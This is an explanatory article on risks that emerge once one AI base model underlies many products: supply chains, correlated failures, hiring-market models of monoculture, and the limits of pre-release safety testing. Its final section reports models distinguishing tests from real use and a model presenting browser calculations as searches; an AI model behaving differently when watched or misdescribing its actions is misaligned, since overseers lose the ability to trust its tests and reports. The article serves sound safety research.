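# Risks that appear only once an AI model is widely adopted

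## How one model comes to sit under many products

A base model is a large, general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model on which other organisations build their own products. Some harms from a base model are absent or undetectable at release and appear only once many independent organisations rely on it. Their products can then fail together, be compromised by the same attack or reject the same people. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models.

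The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the base model. A deployer puts into use a product or decision process that runs on the model, such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's note-taking software. Customers, patients and job applicants deal with the deployer and may never learn the developer's name.

Other firms often stand between a model's developer and its users. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and specialised knowledge. The user's own settings then shape the answers further. Each party can normally see and change only its own part. In a second, invented case, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace mental-health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages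 about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels the result a crisis, and an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run) produces a therapeutic reply. Nobody in the chain sees the whole process, and the company ends up with a formal report on someone who had a moment of stress.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces business relationships between organisations, starting from 36 model providers. The team collected over 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract the relationships in them. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations, with links ranging from investment to the supply of models. In one chain, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. When the team checked 50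 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, and for four of the others the source was inconclusive. The map can show that a dependency exists, but it can't rule one out, because private contracts don't appear in public documents.

Cost is a major reason many products share one model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own automated systems. A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many businesses in the EU modify existing models instead of developing their own.

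### Four ways of building on a model

With hosted access, the model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and the deployer's software sends it requests over the internet and receives answers. Every deployer on the same version uses the same parameters, and usually the same servers and provider-side safety filters. Deployers add their own system prompt (standing instructions that accompany each request), documents for the model to draw on, and tools for it to operate. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats such additions as separate from the model because the model's creator intends others to change them. An update by the developer can reach every deployer at once, whether it introduces a fault or repairs one.

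Fine-tuning means training the base model further on the deployer's own examples, which alters its parameters or adds a small set of new ones. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power and the deployer supplies specialised data and expertise. Two firms discussed in the paper fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data. Products fine-tuned from the same base model still share their starting parameters and much of what the model learned in its original training.

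Experiments are needed to show how much shared behaviour survives fine-tuning. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more uniform outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, but sharing a base model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how the deployer adapted it. A common base model is therefore a reason to look for common failures, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

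A deployer can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The parameters, or weights, start out the same as in every other copy, but the deployer controls the servers and may control the safety filters, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor repair them. People can also modify downloaded models and share the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One IBM base model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from it, thirteen were quantised versions (the same parameters at lower numerical precision, which take less computing power to run) and five were fine-tuned. Every later generation came from two of those five. Models in the same family resembled each other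 more than random pairs did. The study compared the models' labels and documentation rather than their answers, so it doesn't show whether flaws pass from a model to its derivatives.

Intermediaries now operate between the developers and end users of open-weight models, compressing, fine-tuning or repackaging other people's base models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found this layer of intermediaries in the records of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. A deployer who downloads a model from an intermediary also depends on the original developer, perhaps without having considered that developer.

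The dependency is hardest to see when a deployer buys a finished product with someone else's model inside. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base. Within hours, VentureBeat reported, an outside developer intercepted the product's network traffic and found an identifier showing that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company selected Kimi K2.5, continued its training on code and then trained it by reinforcement (rewarding successful attempts) on programming tasks. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That figure does not measure how many of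 Kimi's weaknesses Composer 2 kept. The successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Hiring software can also conceal a shared model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the vendor pymetrics, notes that if a vendor uses one model for two employers, someone who applies to both gets the same score twice. Very few applicants in its data were in exactly that position. More often, they applied for several jobs screened by different pymetrics models.

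### Three firms and ten candidates

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give a small example of what shared mistakes do to the person at the end of the chain. Three companies are hiring, and there are ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. That can happen in more than one way:

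| Candidate | Wrongly rejected by (same mistakes) | Wrongly rejected by (different mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms A, B and C | Firm A |
| 2 | Firms A, B and C | Firm A |
| 3 | none | Firm B |
| 4 | none | Firm B |
| 5 | none | Firm C |
| 6 | none | Firm C |
| 7 to 10 | none | none |

Every firm makes the same number of mistakes in both columns. When the mistakes coincide, two people get no offers, and when they differ, six people each lose one offer and keep two. Going from one offer to none usually hurts a person far more than going from three to two, and an average error rate doesn't measure that difference.

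Toups and colleagues use the term failure matrix for a table of people or cases against systems, with a mark wherever a system failed. A person whom every system fails has suffered a systemic failure, which in hiring means rejection from every position they applied for. Some systemic failures will occur by chance, so the team compares their rate with an independence baseline, the rate of joint failure expected if each system failed independently. For three firms with 20% error rates, the baseline is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or eight candidates in a thousand. If all three firms fail the same candidates, the rate is two in ten, which is twenty-five times as high. When the failures of several deployers coincide more often than the baseline rate, they are called correlated failures.

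The example assumes that firms have a place for everyone they find good enough. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that the number of jobs does not depend on which software the firms use. With ten candidates and eight posts, two people go without whether or not the firms share a ranking; a shared ranking only changes which two. Even under a shared ranking, a runner-up at one firm can be the next firm's first choice. The objection is good for hiring but weaker where nobody is competing for places. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the case of a person whose way of speaking no voice assistant on the market can recognise, which excludes that person without benefiting anyone else.

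### Three classes of harm

The harms that surface after wide adoption have different causes, and it helps to keep three classes apart.

Some faults are present in the model at release but occur too rarely for tests to find them. If one request in a million triggers a dangerous answer, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. Once the model's deployers together handle ten million requests a day, the model gives a dangerous answer about ten times a day.

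Joint harms exist only in the pattern of outcomes across deployers. In the example of the two candidates whom all three firms reject, each firm would find two ordinary mistakes in its own files. Someone would have to compare all three sets of files to see that the other firms had rejected them too. Kathleen Creel, one of Toups's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that software providers may be unaware that their systems all fail the same people.

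Adoption-driven harms arise because wide use changes what attackers, users or markets do. One example is the search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Hardly anyone will spend weeks looking for a jailbreak that works on one obscure product, but the search becomes worthwhile if the same jailbreak would work on several hundred. Tests on release day cannot measure this effort because it has not happened yet.

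The classes can overlap in a single incident. For example, an attacker drawn to a model by its popularity may find a rare fault and use it against every deployer on the same day.

### Concentration risk and correlation risk

Concentration risk is the risk that one event harms many deployers because they depend on the same supplier or component. If a developer's servers go down, every product that needs them stops working. Survey researchers and regulators can estimate how many deployers depend on each supplier. The obvious way for a deployer to protect itself is to have a second supplier.

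That protection may do little against correlation risk, the risk that systems from different suppliers make the same errors because they are similar. Their developers may, for instance, have used much the same training data or methods. Toups and colleagues examined commercial recognition services from rival companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

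Outside observers often cannot tell which of the two risks they are seeing. Toups told Stanford HAI that the team knew nothing about the training data or models underneath the commercial services, so the services may have shared a component or merely resembled one another. Disclosure is becoming rarer among downloadable models too. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A company that split its programming work between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 as a precaution would still have depended on one base model, despite having two suppliers.

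### From maize to software to AI

The term monoculture comes from farming, where the best-known warning is the American maize crop of 1970. Seed companies had come to rely on a type called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which by then made up 85% of US maize acreage, according to PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus (southern leaf spot)*. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had been a minor problem in the United States until 1969, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, written soon after the event. Then a new race of the fungus appeared to which the Texas type was unusually susceptible. It destroyed 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion, according to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017). Wide planting of the Texas type in the US gave the fungus a huge number of suitable hosts, but it may not have created the new race, since scientists had found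 the mutation in the Philippines as early as 1961. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) calls it remarkable that the epidemic lasted only one year.

Computer security researchers adopted the word "monoculture" in the 1990s. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably used it first, at a workshop in 1997. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows and made the comparison with farming explicit. They argued that spare machines protect against random breakdowns but do little against an attack that can reach all of them when they share the same weakness. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, called the extra danger of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Popular products attract more attackers, and an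 infection spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches run the same software.

Other security specialists thought the warning too simple. Geer acknowledged that a uniform system is easier to manage. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended monoculture combined with automated diversity, which varies the internal details of each copy so that one attack does not work on all of them. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, had second thoughts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that one system run by experts can be safer than two run by less expert people, and that two systems provide very little diversity anyway compared with the hundreds of varieties that South American potato growers have.

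Kleinberg and Raghavan brought the idea to algorithmic hiring and lending in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a mathematical model to argue that a shared algorithm carries risks even without a sudden shock such as a blight. Raghavan now advises caution about the farming comparison, writing with Hedden that a quick analogy should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad. The comparison is also loose because the Texas maize plants all had the same susceptibility, as did the Windows machines, more or less, while products on one base model may have very different prompts, filters and further training. Someone has to measure how far those products still share a weakness.

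## What mathematical models say about many decision-makers using one system

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose 100 deployers use the same base model and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one deployer fails per day whether or not the failures are connected, but a connection changes how often several fail on the same day.

If n deployers each fail with probability p, and every pair of them has correlation r, then the variance of the number failing on a given day is

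np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the swings. A correlation of 0 means that one deployer's failure gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The formula adds p(1 − p) for each deployer and 2rp(1 − p) for each pair. A hundred deployers make 4,950 pairs, so even with a weak correlation, the pairs can add more to the variance than the individual deployers do.

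| Correlation r | Average number failing per day | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 9.9 |

If 100 deployers each fail on one day in 100 and their failures are uncorrelated, ten or more fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If the correlation is 1, all 100 fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99. A single deployer sees the same record in both cases.

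The middle row is harder to interpret, because very different patterns produce a correlation of about 0.1. In one pattern, deployers fail independently of one another on almost all days, but on one day in a thousand a fault in the shared model stops all 100. In another, every deployer is more likely to fail on one day in eleven, when about eleven of them do, and none fail on the other days. A hospital regulator would prepare very differently for these two patterns, but p and r alone don't show which one to expect.

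Adding more deployers doesn't help much either. Independent failures average out, so the share of deployers failing each day becomes steadier as their number grows. But with a correlation of 0.1 between failures, the standard deviation of that share stays above about three percentage points, however many deployers there are.

The formula treats the correlation r as an input, which has to be estimated from benchmark studies for real models. It also holds the error rate p fixed, although a deployer usually adopts a shared model because it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative. The formula therefore leaves open whether the gain in accuracy makes up for the correlation.

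### Two firms and one shared ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, studies that problem in a market where two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm makes fewer errors than an evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

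An example with three candidates shows what can go wrong. A is excellent, while B and C are worth almost nothing, though B is better than C. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair a ranking puts in the wrong order divides its probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator puts A first 57.1% of the time, second 28.6% and last 14.3%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 60.2%, 27.4% and 12.4%.

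If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so they miss A whenever it ranks A last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If both use evaluators, they miss A only when the first firm's evaluator ranks B or C first and the second firm's evaluator then prefers the other of those two to A. That happens 11.6% of the time. Although each evaluator is worse than the algorithm, together they miss A less often because the second assesses A independently of the first.

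The firms nevertheless choose the algorithm, as each one's chance of hiring A shows:

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| The algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 43.8% chance instead of the 44.2% both could have had. The paper compares this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

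The general theorem is that, for evaluators of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking.

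The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own evaluators. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm does better with its evaluator, because an independent first choice is better than the algorithm's second choice. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually does equally well with either against this rival. It would do better if both firms used evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms strictly prefer it, although both would be better off if neither used it.

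The range in which this happens can be narrow. If the algorithm's factor in the small case rises from 2.2 to 2.4, the two firms together hire A 89.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% when they use the evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example, with three candidates and bell-shaped errors, in which sharing reduces the total value hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, sharing lowers what each firm gets from 0.552 to 0.551. There is no loss in the Plackett–Luce model, where each place in a ranking is a fresh draw from the remaining candidates. With 15 candidates and a different kind of error, a firm can even do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

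### How large the loss can get

The 2021 paper left open how bad the outcome could be in general. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answer this in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (This Kleinberg is Robert, not Jon.) In their model, the total value hired under the best possible arrangement is at most twice the total when every firm chooses for itself and none wants to switch. This ratio is called the price of anarchy.

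The proof considers the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. When firms choose for themselves, other firms may hire candidates worth at least half of this group's total value before the intended employers choose. Those candidates are still employed, so society keeps at least half the value. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when the intended employers choose, and they could get at least that much by switching to the ranking they would use under the best arrangement. None of them wants to switch, so they must already be getting at least that much.

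The paper calls this answer "rather reassuring". That seems generous, because a price of 2 means a market can lose half the value it could have had, and the paper gives an example that comes close. In the example, a large pool of candidates contains only two valuable ones, one slightly better than the other. Every firm uses the same ranking, which reliably puts the better one first and orders everyone else at random. The best candidate gets a job, but the firms almost always overlook the second.

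The bound also requires that, other things being equal, rankings are more likely to put the better of two candidates ahead than behind. Biased rankings can violate this condition. If the correct order of some pair can be only half as likely as the wrong one, the bound weakens from 2 to 5, and with arbitrary rankings the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The model also assumes that no candidate has negative value. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* allows for workers who cost more than they produce, in which case a shared algorithm can turn a positive total value into a negative one.

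### Many firms and many applicants

A model of two firms with one post each leaves out much of a real job market, including applicants' preferences. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model many firms, with fewer posts than applicants, and let applicants prefer some firms to others. A firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score, with the same error. Under polyculture, each firm uses its own system, so its score has a separate error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the posts.

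For example, a market might have jobs for half the applicants, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and scoring errors spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, as in some of the paper's simulations. If all firms use the same score, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a job equals their true value, however many firms there are. An applicant at 0.9 has a 90% chance and one at 0.3 has a 30% chance. If each firm scores applicants separately, the first applicant's chance approaches 100% as the number of firms grows, and the second's approaches zero.

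This happens because an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so only their highest score matters. When there are a great many firms, nearly every applicant gets at least one score with an error close to +0.5. Everyone's highest score is therefore too high by almost the same amount, and true value decides who gets a job. Together the firms select the best applicants without sharing information, even if each firm's scores are much noisier than the shared algorithm's.

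Firms therefore lose from monoculture in this model. Weaker applicants gain, since a lucky shared score can get them a job they would hardly ever get otherwise. Strong applicants face a trade-off. A shared score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them, so everyone hired under monoculture works at their favourite firm. But an unlucky score shuts a strong applicant out everywhere, and a cautious one might well prefer a less attractive job that is almost certain.

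Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending more applications, because ten firms that use the same score give an applicant no more chances than one. Peng and Garg consider this a benefit. They cite figures from the Common App, a US college application system, in which students who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

How well polyculture works depends on the type of error. If scores are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, the highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan point to later work by Peng and Garg in which separate evaluations with such errors become no better than a lottery as the number of firms grows. Polyculture also needs the separate evaluations to be independent, but recruiters share prejudices, for example about accents and looks, and rival algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

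### Exclusion and the case for randomising

In Peng and Garg's model, the same number of people go without a job whether employers share one hiring tool or use different ones. This is a problem for the most prominent objection to monoculture, which Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made in 2022. They argue that when many employers use the same flawed tool, it can shut one person out of a whole area of life, and that an exclusion that large needs a justification. Arbitrary reasons don't provide one, and even the tool's usefulness to employers may not be enough. They don't think a single employer wrongs a good applicant by turning them away for an arbitrary reason.

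In the abstract of a 2025 talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, Creel notes that human mistakes usually vary from person to person, whereas someone repeatedly assessed by the same model may face the same wrongful rejection each time. The same can happen with different models trained on the same data, so her concern extends beyond a single vendor.

Hedden and Raghavan also discuss an unpublished manuscript in which Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the moral theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone who bears its burdens could reasonably reject it. On this view, people whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for individual firms to randomise.

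Suppose ten firms use the same screening software, and each also picks one in twenty of the rejected applications at random for a recruiter to read. If the software rejects an applicant at all ten firms, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one recruiter reads the application (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Without the random picks, the chance is zero. The firms can keep the same software, but their recruiters have to read more applications or skip some that the software ranked higher.

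### Jobs, thresholds and human attention

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to the exclusion argument is that the number of jobs is fixed. They accept that this reply fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Separate algorithms then leave fewer people without a job, but only because the firms create more jobs, and nobody has shown that a variety of hiring software lowers unemployment.

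They also argue that monoculture is not necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups. A single algorithm may be more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to all share that bias, but people can end up jobless under polyculture without any firm ranking them low. If every firm has one post and a different favourite, a candidate whom all the firms rank second may get nothing. Monoculture is more dangerous if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and polyculture can be more dangerous if none is. A single ranking is also easier to inspect for discrimination.

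Variety also doesn't guarantee that different people are left out each time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top choice, so A and C are hired and B is left out. A year later both firms reverse their rankings, and B is left out again.

These replies work for jobs because a person can hold only one at a time. Human attention is different, since ten recruiters can all read the same person's application. Imagine that 100 people apply for ten jobs, one at each of ten firms, and each firm has time to read 20 applications. If the firms share a screening algorithm, they all read the same 20 applications, and no recruiter sees the other 80 people. If their screening were completely unrelated, only about 11 people would go unseen (100 × 0.8¹⁰), although ten people get jobs in both cases. Real screening software would fall somewhere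 between these extremes.

Creel and the two defenders of monoculture, Hedden and Raghavan, are largely counting different things. Creel counts the people who get human consideration, and a shared screening system can reduce that number even when the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan count the people who get jobs. They grant that an interview can be good practice or boost confidence, but doubt that a recruiter's brief look at an application is worth much to someone who never hears of it and doesn't get the job.

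Their model assumes that algorithms make the entire hiring decision. They present this as the extreme case and infer that if it is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. That inference is reasonable for the number of people hired, but it doesn't extend to the number of people a recruiter considers, which exists only where humans still make part of the decision. Most of the evidence on real hiring software concerns this first stage, which determines whom a recruiter considers. For instance, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reports that among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce.

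The number of jobs is not completely fixed either. Hedden and Raghavan mention, as a small caveat, that firms all pursuing the same few candidates may waste their searches and leave posts empty. They think lending and college admissions work roughly like hiring, since banks have limited money to lend and colleges have limited places. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

Many products built on base models, such as voice assistants, have no such limit. When every diagnostic tool misses the same patient's illness, no other patient benefits, so shared errors can increase the number of people whom every system fails.

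### Lost information, and one ensemble for everyone

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture loses information. Ten independent evaluations of a candidate contain more information than one, and decision-makers who all rely on one shared score miss what the other nine would have added.

They propose an ensemble, a single system that combines the scores of many others. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 candidates, comparing one shared score, a separate score for each firm (polyculture), and a shared score that averaged all the separate ones. The averaged score led to the best hires. Separate scores did almost as well, and the single shared score did worse. Under polyculture, each decision uses only part of the firms' combined information, whereas the ensemble uses all of it for every decision.

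The objection they find most compelling is that a system that always picks whatever looks best so far may never correct a mistaken assessment of someone. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone. With several separate systems, the others could still show the candidate after an unlucky start on one.

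Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for a long series of people who each choose between two options of unknown quality by picking the one with the better record. If the series is long enough, the group is more likely to misjudge which option is better when everyone shares one record than when separate groups keep their own. Hiring requires some exploration because firms cannot all employ the same favourite. In their simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, separate systems still did better than an ordinary monoculture. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information lost the least value, and by the end it identified the best candidates about as well as the separate systems.

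In practice the problem may be milder. Google and Netflix show some results they rate lower to learn about them, and people with unusual tastes do some exploring for everyone else.

It is much less clear that anyone could build the ensemble. One firm may give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media, and somebody would have to collect all this information for every candidate. Reproducing the judgement of hundreds of hiring managers would mean asking each of them about every applicant, which, as Hedden and Raghavan admit, might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They expect competition to solve part of the problem, since a firm gains an advantage by finding good people whom the shared system overlooks.

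If everyone relies on the same ensemble, their failures still coincide completely. Suppose the ensemble halves the failure rate in the opening example from 1% to 0.5%. With a correlation of 1, the variance in the number of failures is still about 50, compared with 0.99 for 100 independent systems that fail twice as often. An ensemble may therefore suit a hiring market, where average decision quality matters most, better than a group of hospitals that must not all fail on the same day.

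### Training models that do not share their errors

Ensembles and randomisation change how firms use their models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) instead ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They prove results for yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether to approve a loan, and measure the chance that every model gets a given person wrong.

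The answer depends on where the errors come from, and some come from the data. Suppose one creditworthy applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and the training data contain 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from that group. If so, all the models may reject its members, because the data contain no evidence that they are good borrowers. Training more models on the same data doesn't help. With 5,000 people in the data, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that in some cases, whatever the learning method, pushing the chance of joint failure below a target γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ.

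Other errors come from chance in the training process itself, such as the random numbers it starts with. A developer can train again on the same data with new random numbers, hoping for different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the method is pointwise replicable, meaning that with the same random numbers but fresh data it nearly always gives a person the same answer. The data then hardly affect the answer, so the random numbers must account for most of the errors, and new ones give the person a new chance.

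In the theorem, q is the probability that a model from a single training run is wrong about a person, and ρ is the probability that its answer changes with fresh data. When q is below one half, the chance that k models are all wrong about the person is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ, for all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and three models, this limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for at least 90% of datasets. Fully independent models would all be wrong only 0.0125% of the time, so the guarantee is much weaker than independence.

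It also requires a lot of data, since the amount needed for replicability grows at least roughly with 1/ρ². For a small number of models, the paper recommends the simpler method of training each on a separate portion of the data. If each portion is large enough to train an accurate model, the errors are independent and the chance that all k models fail is qᵏ.

An appendix covers deployers who fine-tune the same base model. Suppose the original training is equally likely to produce either of two base models. Products fine-tuned from the first never fail a certain applicant, and products fine-tuned from the second fail that applicant 40% of the time, so the average failure rate is 20%. If three firms use separately trained base models, all three fail the applicant 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. If they share one base model, the figure is half of 0.4³, or 3.2%, even though each firm fine-tunes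 independently. Repeating the fine-tuning generally cannot fix a weakness that comes from the base model.

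## What tests before release can and cannot measure

To apply such mathematical models to a real base model, a regulator would need to know the base model's error rate, its market share and how much its errors overlap with those of other systems. On release day, the developer has little more than estimates of the error rate from its own tests. Developers usually publish these test results in a document called a system card.

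### What developers test in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Some of the tests it reports measure whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attack computer systems or speed up AI research. Others measure how the model responds to harmful requests, whether it deceives users or evades monitoring, and whether instructions hidden in a web page or file can take control of it (prompt injection). The card also covers the model's welfare and how well it does tasks such as programming. Anthropic ran most of the tests, and outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the rest.

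*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the November system card for the next version. In one test, people used the model on a research task involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Like most system-card results, this one concerns what people can do with one model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks, health advice, invented facts, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and how well overseers can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, again assesses the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and improving AI itself.

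Neither Anthropic's September card nor the Astra card's chapters on safety, robustness, alignment and monitoring have a heading for a measure taken across deployers, such as how often two products built on the model fail the same person. Anthropic comes closest with its separate prompt-injection tests for programming, computer use and web browsing, but these cover three uses of one model under Anthropic's control. OpenAI tested whether Astra looks for or responds to messages from other AI agents, which involves several agents but not several deployers. Developers could hardly report much more about deployers, because a new model has only a few early customers.

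### Rare faults and the rule of three

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which takes 3/n as the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure.

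After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A model that failed at that rate and was used a billion times a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the 10,000 trials can't establish that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the developer recognises every failure. If the grading software detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. Most safety tests don't sample real use at random. Developers choose difficult prompts because ordinary ones would produce too few failures to study. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took such prompts from real use and from human testers trying to defeat the safeguards. Difficult prompts help find faults, but the failure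 rate on them doesn't translate directly into a failure rate in everyday use.

Models can also often recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and had it classify each as a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, trials without failures are weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies.

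Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose deployment simulation as a remedy. They take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details and the older model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Software then grades the new replies for misbehaviour. After release, the team grades real conversations in the same way to check the simulation's forecast.

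OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation's estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

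Some forecasts were much worse. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation did better than this assumption mainly where rates changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

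Even an accurate simulation can miss rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times a day. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. For such faults, OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and on people who try to make the model fail.

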